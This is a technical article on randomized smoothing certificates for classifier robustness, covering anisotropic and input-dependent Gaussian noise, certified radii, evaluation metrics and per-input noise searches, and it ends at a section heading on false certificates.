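# Anisotropic and input-dependent noise in randomized smoothing certificates

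## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and the cost of one fixed noise level

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique that makes a classifier's predictions provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs, on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a computable size can alter the result. In the standard form, the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every input dimension, and is the same for every input. Later methods try to enlarge the guarantee by dropping one or both of these restrictions. They use anisotropic noise, whose strength varies between dimensions or directions, input-dependent noise, whose parameters are computed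 from the input, or a combination of the two.

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberately chosen change δ to an input x, too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many training methods to resist such changes, but stronger attacks broke most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate is instead a proof that no attack within a stated distance of x can succeed. The usual distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each.

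A certificate is sound if it is true of the classifier actually in use, on perturbed inputs as well as on the original, up to a stated failure probability α. Under attack, the system receives only x + δ, so the proof must cover the procedure that computes the answer at x + δ. A sound method can still be conservative and fail to certify a radius that is safe.

### The certified radius

Call the ordinary classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns, at an input x, the class that f gives most often on x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. The number σ is the noise level. Let c_A be the most frequent class and p_A its probability under the noise, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns c_A for every perturbation with norm below

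R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2 and the certified radius is about 1.0. With the same σ, the radius is about 0.5 at p_A = 0.84 and zero at p_A = 0.5.

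Most implementations use the short form, which is valid with many classes too because p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A. However, it can certify a smaller radius than the full formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points to the case where the top class wins with less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the full formula certifies a radius of about 0.18 and the short one certifies nothing. Such split votes are more common at high noise levels.

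The theorem holds for any base classifier f, including networks of any size and design. The radius R is also tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that changes its prediction, so these two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius. For a particular f, the true stable region may be far larger, and Cohen and colleagues construct an f for which g never changes its prediction while the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. A larger certificate requires more information about f or different noise. Changing the noise can also change the shape of the certified region, which is always a ball under isotropic Gaussian noise, the most common choice according to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

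### Two proofs

The original proof works by finding the worst base classifier f consistent with what we know. For a fixed perturbation δ and two classes, suppose we know only that f returns c_A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The worst such f returns c_A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical hypothesis testing, we can construct it by ranking all points z by how much more likely they are as noisy copies of x + δ than as noisy copies of x. This f errs on the highest-ranked points until its errors make up a share 1 − p_A of the noisy copies of x.

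Both noise distributions are Gaussians with the same σ, so the squared terms in their densities cancel, and the log of the likelihood ratio is δᵀz/σ² plus a constant. The ranking therefore depends only on how far z lies along δ, and the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns c_A on noisy copies of x + δ with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the worked example, the probability of 0.977 falls at worst to 0.84 for a perturbation of norm 0.5 and to 0.5 for one of norm 1.0.

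*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by bounding how steeply a class's smoothed score p(x), its probability under the noise, can change with the input x. For a given value p, the slope is greatest when f assigns the class to a half-space, and it then equals 1/σ times the height of the standard bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). Applying Φ⁻¹ to the score divides the slope by that height. So for any f, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

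For the prediction to change, the falling score of c_A must meet the rising score of another class. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the gap between these scores is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) at the original input and shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so the prediction cannot change at any distance less than R. Using the Φ⁻¹ scale helps when the vote is nearly unanimous. The raw score changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, and that bound alone never certifies a radius above about 1.25σ, whereas R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

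Both proofs compare two inputs under the same noise. The common σ makes the worst classifier's boundary flat in the Neyman–Pearson proof and makes p(x) a single function with a bounded slope in the Lipschitz proof. If σ depends on the input, neither proof holds as it stands.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often f returns that class. From the count it computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α, and puts that bound into σΦ⁻¹(·). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Their experiments use α = 0.001, which has become the standard setting. At that setting, a test set of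 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which a deployed system can only approximate with another sample, usually a smaller one. Near the edge of the certified ball, an attacker can push the vote so close to a tie that the prediction procedure often abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g's is still at most α. Prediction takes 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet photograph with 100 noisy copies. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports a total of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at the same sample size as Cohen and colleagues.

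The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it guards against. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image (a 32 × 32 colour photograph from one of ten classes), noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical norm of about 28, while certified radii are around 1. Certified accuracy drops sharply if the network is trained only on clean images, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) illustrates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The usual remedy is to train f on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ. A newer remedy puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as f.

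Researchers report two metrics, certified accuracy and average certified radius (ACR). Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is the smoothed classifier's plain accuracy. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero.

Average certified radius (ACR) is a misleading metric because it gives disproportionate weight to improvements on easy inputs, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts an image's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as large a gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. In their toy example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and a sample size of at least 200, a classifier that always predicts the same label has a higher ACR than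 one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. They recommend reporting, for each radius, the best certified accuracy over all noise levels. The bias matters for input-dependent noise because giving easy images a larger σ is the simplest way to raise ACR.

### What a single noise level costs

The formula for R is proportional to σ, which is a reason to use a lot of noise. Sampling adds another reason, because it caps the radius at a multiple of σ set by n and α. Even if f returns c_A on all n noisy copies, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this cap is about 3.2σ for n = 10,000 and 3.8σ for n = 100,000, so ten times the computation raises it by less than a fifth. An image very far from any decision boundary therefore gets the same certificate as one moderately far away, and a plot of certified accuracy against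 radius drops abruptly to zero at the cap.

However, increasing σ lowers accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) broke down this loss for the evaluation of Cohen and colleagues. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2%, while abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29.0% and errors from 14.8% to 23.8%. Abstentions therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the loss. Drawing more samples or estimating p_B separately can recover some of the accuracy lost to abstentions.

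A geometric cause is harder to fix. Heavy noise around a point in a small, enclosed decision region lands mostly outside the region, so smoothing shrinks such regions and open-ended ones expand into their place. If a class occupies a single region that fits inside a ball of radius ρ, the region disappears by the time σ reaches ρ√(K/d), where K is the number of classes and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is about 0.06ρ. The effect also varies by class. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements in which accuracy on cats dropped from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. Training on noisy images only partly reduces the shrinkage.

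The certified radius of a given input therefore tends to rise with σ at first, then fall once Φ⁻¹(p_A) shrinks faster than σ grows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows this for simple geometric regions and finds that the average radius over real data follows a similar pattern, peaking somewhere between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for plain Gaussian training are consistent with this, with an ACR of 0.486 at σ = 0.25, 0.562 at σ = 0.5 and 0.534 at σ = 1.0.

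The trade-off is clearer in certified accuracy at each radius than in the average. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified CIFAR-10 at three fixed noise levels, with n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. Their base classifier removed the noise with a diffusion model and then applied a pretrained image classifier. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
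|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap on the radius, which is about 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and about 1.6 at σ = 0.5. No noise level is best at every radius. Setting σ = 1.0 certifies a radius of 2.0 for about one image in twenty, but plain accuracy is nearly 39 points lower than at σ = 0.25. The results in the bottom row would be somewhat better if this classifier had been tuned to heavy noise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level, and certified accuracy at σ = 1.0 matched that at σ = 0.5 for radius 1.0 (22% each) and was higher for radius 1.5 (14% against 8%). Plain accuracy still fell from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.0.

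These totals over a test set don't show how much individual images differ. Sun and colleagues also searched for the σ that gives each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius. The best σ varies widely between images, and the curves of radius against σ for five sample images peak in different places. An image near a decision boundary needs little noise to keep the vote from going to the neighbouring class, while one deep inside its region needs a lot to keep the sampling cap from limiting its radius. Choosing σ separately for every image would serve both, but x + δ might then receive a different σ from x, and the two proofs apply only when both have the same σ.

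## Fixed noise with a different strength in each dimension

Both proofs still hold when the strength of the noise differs between dimensions, provided that every input receives noise from the same distribution. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the variances σ₁², …, σ_d² of the noise in the d dimensions. For example, a designer might add a little noise to the central pixels of a photograph and a lot to the borders. Non-zero entries off the diagonal make the noise in different dimensions correlated, so the directions in which it is strongest and weakest no longer line up with individual pixels. Because Σ is fixed, an attacker who changes x to x + δ cannot change the noise distribution.

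### From a ball to an ellipsoid

A change of units reduces the problem to the standard theorem. Measure each dimension in multiples of its own standard deviation, so that xᵢ becomes zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ. In these units the noise has standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Let f′ be the classifier that takes z, converts it back to the original units and applies f. The standard theorem holds for any base classifier, so it holds for f′. With σ = 1, it guarantees the prediction against every change of norm below ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). In the new units, the perturbation δ has components δᵢ/σᵢ. For a full covariance matrix the argument is the same with z = Σ^(−1/2)x, and the norm of the rescaled perturbation is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The certificate in the original units is therefore

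√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This region is an ellipsoid. With a diagonal Σ, its semi-axis along dimension i is σᵢ times the right-hand side. The probabilities p_A and p_B are now vote shares under the anisotropic noise, and the usual sampling procedure still estimates them. The ellipsoid is tight in the same sense as the ball.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, derived the same ellipsoid from the Lipschitz proof, by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed score changes by at most 1 per unit of rescaled distance. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, stated the result as the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. Its radius is min(σᵢ) · ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), so only the smallest standard deviation enters the formula.

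Suppose a two-dimensional input is smoothed with noise of standard deviations 0.25 and 1, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2, so about 97.7% of the noisy copies agree. Under the short form of the radius, the certified region is an ellipse with semi-axes 0.5 and 2, and the largest ball inside it has radius 0.5. The proxy radius, the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipse, is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the geometric mean of the standard deviations, or 2 × √(0.25 × 1) = 1.0. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 and the same p_A certifies a ball of radius 1.0. The two regions have equal area, but the ball guarantees twice the radius against an attacker who can choose the direction. Neither region contains the other, since a change of 0.6 along the first dimension is inside only the ball and a change of 1.5 along the second is inside only the ellipse.

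This example assumes that p_A is the same for both kinds of noise, but anisotropic noise is attractive only if it gives a higher p_A than isotropic noise of similar overall strength. To certify a ball of radius 1.0 here, anisotropic noise would need Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 4, which is above the sampling cap of about 3.8 at n = 100,000.

Let s be the smallest standard deviation. Gaussian noise with covariance Σ is the sum of isotropic Gaussian noise at level s and independent Gaussian noise with covariance Σ − s²I, where I is the identity matrix. Anisotropic smoothing is therefore isotropic smoothing at level s, applied to a base classifier whose input already has the extra noise. This extra noise enlarges the certified ball only if it raises p_A, but more noise usually lowers p_A. The extra noise can lengthen the other axes of the ellipsoid much more easily.

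### Other norms and other kinds of noise

Some certificates limit the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes. For these, Eiras and colleagues use uniform noise, which in dimension i takes any value between −λᵢ and λᵢ with equal probability. Their certificate is

Σᵢ |δᵢ|/λᵢ ≤ p_A − p_B,

where Σᵢ denotes a sum over dimensions. The region is a generalized cross-polytope, which is a rhombus in two dimensions and a stretched octahedron in three. The noisy copies of x fill a box with sides 2λᵢ. Moving the box by δ pushes at most a share Σᵢ |δᵢ|/(2λᵢ) of it outside its old position, so no class can gain or lose more than that share of the votes. The gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most twice as much. With λ₁ = 0.25, λ₂ = 1, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the corners of the rhombus are at distances of about 0.24 and 0.95. Since p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, the region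 never extends beyond λᵢ along any axis, however unanimous the vote.

The change of units works for any noise that already has a certificate. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) proved this as a general theorem in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* and based their method, UCAN, on it. Suppose noise ε guarantees the prediction against every δ with ‖δ‖_p below some R(p_A, p_B), where p denotes the choice of norm. Then for any invertible matrix A and fixed offset μ, the noise Aε + μ guarantees the prediction whenever ‖A⁻¹δ‖_p is below the same R, with p_A and p_B measured under the new noise. The proof absorbs A and μ into the base classifier, as above. Hong and colleagues write Σ for A and call it a covariance, but for standard normal ε the covariance of the new noise is AAᵀ.

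The theorem converts many known certificates. For Laplace noise of scale λ and the ℓ1 norm, the condition becomes Σᵢ |δᵢ|/σᵢ ≤ −λ log(2(1 − p_A)), where σᵢ now multiplies the basic noise in dimension i. For Gaussian noise and the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any dimension, it becomes maxᵢ |δᵢ|/σᵢ ≤ λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. The offset μ does not appear in any of the conditions and matters only because it affects the votes.

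Hong and colleagues also argue that their linear transformation yields tighter certificates than the Lipschitz proof. This is mistaken for Gaussian noise, because both proofs give the same ellipsoid. Hong and Hong had already described their result as identical to that of Eiras and colleagues. The advantage of the transformation is that it needs no new proof for each kind of noise.

Rescaling doesn't work on discrete parts of an input, such as words. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify classifiers that take both an image and text, with Gaussian noise on the image and discrete noise on the text. They return to the Neyman–Pearson argument and rank noisy copies by their joint likelihood ratio. The resulting certificate has a closed form and covers attacks that change both parts at once. They test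 it on safety filters that judge an image and its text together.

### What volume measures

An ellipsoid has no single radius, so comparing it with a ball requires a convention. Eiras and colleagues consider one certificate superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. This criterion is hard to dispute but leaves most pairs unranked, and for those they compare volumes using the proxy radius.

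Their argument for volume starts from the fact that a ball can't extend past the nearest decision boundary. If the boundary is close in one direction and distant in all others, the ball is small and the certificate omits nearly all of the safe region. They cite evidence that there are often only a few adversarial directions in a small neighbourhood of an input. In a toy two-dimensional dataset, they show one input where the boundary curves so evenly around it that the best ellipse is nearly a circle, and another where the best ellipse is much larger than the best circle.

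Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, defend volume as a measure of robustness with a more extreme design. They compute the principal components of the training images and keep only the first few, the directions in which the images vary most. The classifier projects every input onto these directions, adds isotropic noise there and reconstructs an image to classify. Changes in the discarded directions have no effect, so the certified region is a cylinder, round in the retained directions and unlimited in the others. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary classifiers were vulnerable to perturbations in the discarded directions, which contribute nothing to accuracy. The cylinder therefore adds protection where real attacks succeed. This is a better argument than volume alone because it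 considers the directions in which the certified region is long.

The largest ball inside the cylinder still has the radius certified in the retained directions. An attacker limited to a given norm will look for the weakest direction, but a single weak direction barely changes the volume in high dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, shrinking one axis of a ball tenfold cuts the radius of the largest ball inside it tenfold, but multiplies the proxy radius by 10^(−1/3072), a reduction of less than 0.1%. Raw volumes instead make small differences look enormous. Pfrommer and colleagues report volumes many orders of magnitude above those of earlier methods, but in 3,072 dimensions a region 10¹⁰⁰ times larger has a proxy radius only 8% larger.

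The proxy radius overstates protection even against a perturbation in a random direction. If half of the 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the other half have 1, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) is still 2, then the proxy radius is 1.0 and the inner ball has radius 0.5, as in the two-dimensional example. A perturbation in a typical random direction leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 0.69, because the components along the short axes account for most of its length once each component is divided by its standard deviation. Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies further out, in directions with larger components along the long axes.

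Hong and colleagues call the same quantity the Alternative Lebesgue Measure. They correctly describe it as an auxiliary measure of size, not a formal guarantee. However, they write their formula for certified accuracy at a given proxy radius as if the prediction held for every perturbation of that norm, which is true only for isotropic noise. A table that puts an ellipsoid's proxy radius beside another method's ball radius therefore does not compare their worst-case guarantees.

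The ellipsoid itself is sometimes the right description of the threat. If an attacker can alter some sensors or parts of an image more easily than others, a designer can match the ellipsoid's axes to those capabilities and check whether it covers them. The benchmarks for single-label classifiers do not define such attackers.

### Choosing a fixed pattern

A full covariance matrix Σ for a 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 23 billion entries, so most methods use a diagonal Σ. Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, point out that diagonal noise suits data that spread along the coordinate axes but fits the same data badly after a rotation. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, make the same objection and use tilted ellipsoids. Both methods compute the matrix separately for each input. A rotation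 fixed in advance, like the principal components of Pfrommer and colleagues, avoids that complication.

Hong and colleagues tested two kinds of fixed diagonal noise. One of them, pattern-wise noise, has strength κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι at a pixel with coordinates (a, b) measured from the centre of the image, where ι is the strength at the centre and κ sets how fast it increases towards the border. The contours of equal strength are diamonds, circles or squares, depending on the norm. The pattern is based on the assumption that the middle of an image usually matters most.

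A small neural network with a constant input learns the dataset-wise noise, producing one multiplier and one offset for every pixel. It trains together with the classifier. The training objective rewards correct answers on noisy images, plus either a large average multiplier, to increase the proxy radius, or a large smallest multiplier, to increase the ordinary radius. After training, the pattern is the same for every image, so even an attacker who knows it cannot alter it, and the certificate is sound.

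The baseline was isotropic Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and certification used 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. Hong and colleagues scaled the pattern-wise noise to an average strength of about 1. By ordinary radius, pattern-wise noise improved certified accuracy slightly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and reduced it on CIFAR-10, while dataset-wise noise improved it modestly. Both patterns did better by proxy radius, and dataset-wise noise certified some MNIST images at a proxy radius as large as 6.

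The geometry would lead us to expect this difference. Training can raise the average with little loss of accuracy by putting strong noise on unimportant pixels. The ordinary radius depends on the smallest multiplier, so the pixels that need the least noise determine it. In the pattern-wise case, the multiplier at the centre is below the baseline's 1, so the certified ball shrinks unless the vote improves enough to compensate.

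Some of the gain on MNIST comes from using more noise overall. Given the sampling cap, a proxy radius of 6 implies multipliers with a geometric mean of at least 1.6, compared with 1 for the baseline. A fairer test would compare the learned pattern with isotropic noise at several levels. MNIST is also a favourable case because the digits are centred and the margins are nearly always black, so a classifier can learn to ignore very strong noise there.

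On ImageNet, the gains in proxy radius were moderate, and the learned pattern showed no consistent area of reduced noise. Hong and colleagues suggest that the photographs are too varied to share a constant key area. Their largest reported improvements, of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy, come from noise generated separately for each input rather than from either fixed pattern.

### Different noise for different outputs

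Unequal noise has a clearer use when a model makes many predictions from one input. Image segmentation, for instance, labels every pixel, and node classification labels every node of a network. An attacker who wants to change as many labels as possible must do so with a single perturbed input. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) exploit this in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* by giving each output, or group of outputs, its own fixed anisotropic noise. The noise is weak in the parts of the input that matter most to that output and strong elsewhere. To label the top-right corner of a photograph, for example, the method adds little noise there and much more in the bottom-left corner.

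With isotropic noise, every prediction has a certified ball, and whether a perturbation falls inside it depends only on the perturbation's norm ε, not its direction. Considering the outputs together is then no better than counting the radii above ε. It helps when the outputs have certified ellipsoids with different short axes, because a perturbation concentrated on one region of the input can fall outside some ellipsoids while staying inside others.

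Suppose a model has two outputs and its input has two regions, each simplified to one dimension. Output 1 has noise of 0.25 in region 1 and 1 in region 2, output 2 has the reverse, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2 for both. For each output, the smallest perturbation that leaves its certified ellipse has norm 0.5. Leaving both ellipses at once takes a norm of about 0.69, because the attacker has to divide the change between the regions. For any norm between these values, at least one prediction is guaranteed to stay the same, although checking each output alone would certify neither. Isotropic noise of 0.5 with the same p_A would certify both outputs up to 1.0, so two outputs are too few to justify the method here. With fifteen outputs and fifteen regions arranged in the same way, leaving all the ellipsoids takes a norm of about 1.41.

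For real models, Schuchardt and colleagues find the attacker's best division of the perturbation budget with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For ℓ2 attacks, the continuous variables are the squared changes b_d in each input dimension, which sum to at most ε². A binary variable tₙ records whether prediction n still has a guarantee. It can be zero only if Σ_d b_d/σ²_{n,d} ≥ (Φ⁻¹(p_{A,n}))², which means the perturbation has left that output's ellipsoid. The smallest possible sum of the tₙ is a lower bound on the number of predictions that remain unchanged. To keep the problem manageable, the method groups pixels into grid cells, rounds the certificate parameters and allows fractional tₙ, all in ways that keep the lower bound valid.

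They tested segmentation with a U-Net network on 100 images from Pascal-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The baseline, SegCertify, uses the same isotropic noise for all outputs and certifies each pixel separately. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIOU), which compares the predicted and true areas of each class, and robustness by ACR over the predictions. In one comparison, isotropic noise at σ = 0.1 gave an mIOU of 46.3% and an ACR of 0.24. Localized noise with σ from 0.09 to 0.2 raised the mIOU by 6.1 percentage points and the ACR to 0.25. The linear program, which certifies the pixels jointly, was essential to such results. With σ from 0.15 to 1.0, it extended the guarantees to a norm of 1.15, while certifying each pixel alone guaranteed nothing beyond 0.45.

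These comparisons gave each output pixel 10,240 noisy samples under either method. Localized smoothing used a 3 × 5 grid with a different distribution for each cell, so it processed fifteen times as many images. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave the baseline the same total of 153,600 images, it was better over most of the range. Localized smoothing was better only for models with an mIOU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. U-Net's predictions depend too much on distant parts of the image for the extra distributions to generally justify the additional samples. A modified U-Net removes this dependence by labeling each quarter of the image using only the pixels in that quarter. With this model, localized smoothing matched the baseline's mIOU and raised ACR by up to 0.224.

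The results were stronger for node classification on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper has binary attributes that an attacker may add or delete, and the classifier relies mainly on a paper's neighbours. The noise flips attributes at random and is more likely to delete them in clusters of papers that matter less to the prediction. Existing certificates for unequal flipping probabilities take time exponential in the number of distinct probabilities, so Schuchardt and colleagues derived a faster one from the mean and variance of the classifier's scores. With 500,000 total samples per method, localized smoothing achieved better combinations of accuracy and ACR, especially against deletions, and in some cases improved accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

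Sun and colleagues found that ACR is biased towards easy inputs, so the gains in ACR may come mostly from easy pixels or nodes. The method also depends on guessing correctly which parts of the input matter to which output. Distance in the image and closeness in the citation network worked well enough as guesses here. A wrong guess would make the certificate weak, though still sound.

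## Noise optimised for each input, and why the usual radius then fails

The anisotropic methods above fix the noise before any input arrives. Input-dependent methods choose it for each input, because the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images. The simplest of these methods search for that σ for each image, put it into the standard formula and report the resulting plug-in radius. These searches raise the reported radii considerably and need not add much computation to certification. However, a deployed system would repeat the search on every input, including perturbed ones, and the plug-in radius is not a sound certificate for such a system.

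### Gradient ascent on the radius

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, can leave a trained network as it is and optimize only σ. For an input x, they look for the σ that maximizes

R(x, σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x, σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(x, σ))).

This is the standard radius, with p_A and p_B written as functions of σ.

Gradient ascent uses the derivative of R with respect to σ. Sampling gives a poor estimate of this derivative if the random draw itself depends on σ. Alfarra and colleagues therefore use the reparameterization trick. They draw a vector ε̂ from a standard Gaussian and write the noise as σε̂, so the draw doesn't depend on σ. Backpropagation then gives a much less noisy estimate.

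The search for one image runs as follows:

1. Set σ to σ₀, the noise level from the network's training.
2. Draw n standard Gaussian vectors, multiply each by σ, add each to x and run the network on the results.
3. Average the class probabilities that the network outputs, and take the two highest averages as estimates of p_A and p_B.
4. Compute R and its derivative with respect to σ, then add 10⁻⁴ times the derivative to σ.
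5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times, then certify x at the final σ with 100,000 fresh noisy copies.

The search uses class probabilities because a count of votes has no useful derivative. The final certification needs fresh copies because the search tends to select values of σ whose estimates came out high by luck.

In principle, the search cannot reduce the radius, because the objective fixes the class at the one that wins with σ₀, and the best σ for that class gives a radius at least as large as σ₀ does. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it uses whichever class leads at each step, and in most of the experiments n is 1, so each step relies on a single noisy copy. The search still usually helped. It lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. With 900 steps, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took an average of 1.8 seconds instead of 1.6. The same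 search works for uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm, where it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 82% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5.

### Other ways to search

*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the continuous search with 16 candidate values of σ between 0.25 and 1. One search starts at the bottom of the range and another at the top. Each moves through the candidates until the estimated radius falls, and the method keeps the better of the two stopping points. Every estimate uses 500 noisy copies of the image. Starting from both ends makes the method less likely to stop at a minor peak. It took 7.6 steps per image on average, compared with 16 for trying every candidate, and gave almost the same results.

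Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, studied the shape of the curve of radius against σ. Standard convergence guarantees for gradient ascent assume the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.25, at most 6.7% of the curves were concave, and for two ImageNet networks none were. However, 90% to 98% of the curves passed a check for quasiconcavity, which here means that they rise to a single peak and then fall. These percentages are upper bounds because Kung and Chen checked only about 20 values of σ per image, and they did not prove that the pattern holds in general.

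Because the curve has a single peak, a binary search can find it. The method estimates the radius slightly above and slightly below the midpoint of the current range, using 500 noisy copies each time, and keeps the half on the side with the larger estimate. Six rounds narrow a range of width 0.38 to about 0.006 and take about 6,000 runs of the network, compared with 100,000 for the certification itself. The main reason to prefer this to gradient ascent is that the estimated gradient varies greatly with very few noisy copies, whereas its sign hardly changes above about 500. The curve's lack of concavity is a weaker reason, because gradient ascent can also climb a single-peaked curve.

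The table shows each search's results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with Gaussian noise. The first three result columns give certified accuracy in per cent, calculated from the plug-in radius when σ varies by input.

| Search | Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | fixed | 79.9 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 0.591 |
| Alfarra and colleagues | per input | 77.2 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 0.784 |
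| Chen and colleagues | fixed | 66.8 | 45.8 | 24.8 | 0.555 |
| Chen and colleagues | per input | 57.6 | 51.8 | 34.6 | 0.634 |
| Kung and Chen | fixed | – | 41 | 23 | 0.538 |
| Kung and Chen | per input | – | 54 | 31 | 0.658 |

Each row is comparable only with the other row in its pair, because Alfarra and colleagues report the best result at each radius over three training noise levels, while the other pairs use networks trained at σ = 0.5. When Kung and Chen ran Alfarra and colleagues' search, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose only from 41% to 44%.

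Kung and Chen attribute most of their gain to avoiding the sampling cap. An image far from any boundary gets a larger σ, which raises the cap. ACR gives more weight to these easy images. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues' search raised one network's ACR from 0.863 to 0.889 while its plain accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. The search doesn't use the true label, so it will accept a σ at which a wrong class wins by a large margin.

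Training can counter this loss. Chen and colleagues also give each training image its own σ. They raise it if the image stays correctly classified with a larger estimated radius, and lower it if the network misclassifies the image. Combined with adversarial training, this gave a plain accuracy of 70.1% and an ACR of 1.087 on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.4% and 0.811 for the best adversarially trained network with fixed noise.

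### A false certificate in one dimension

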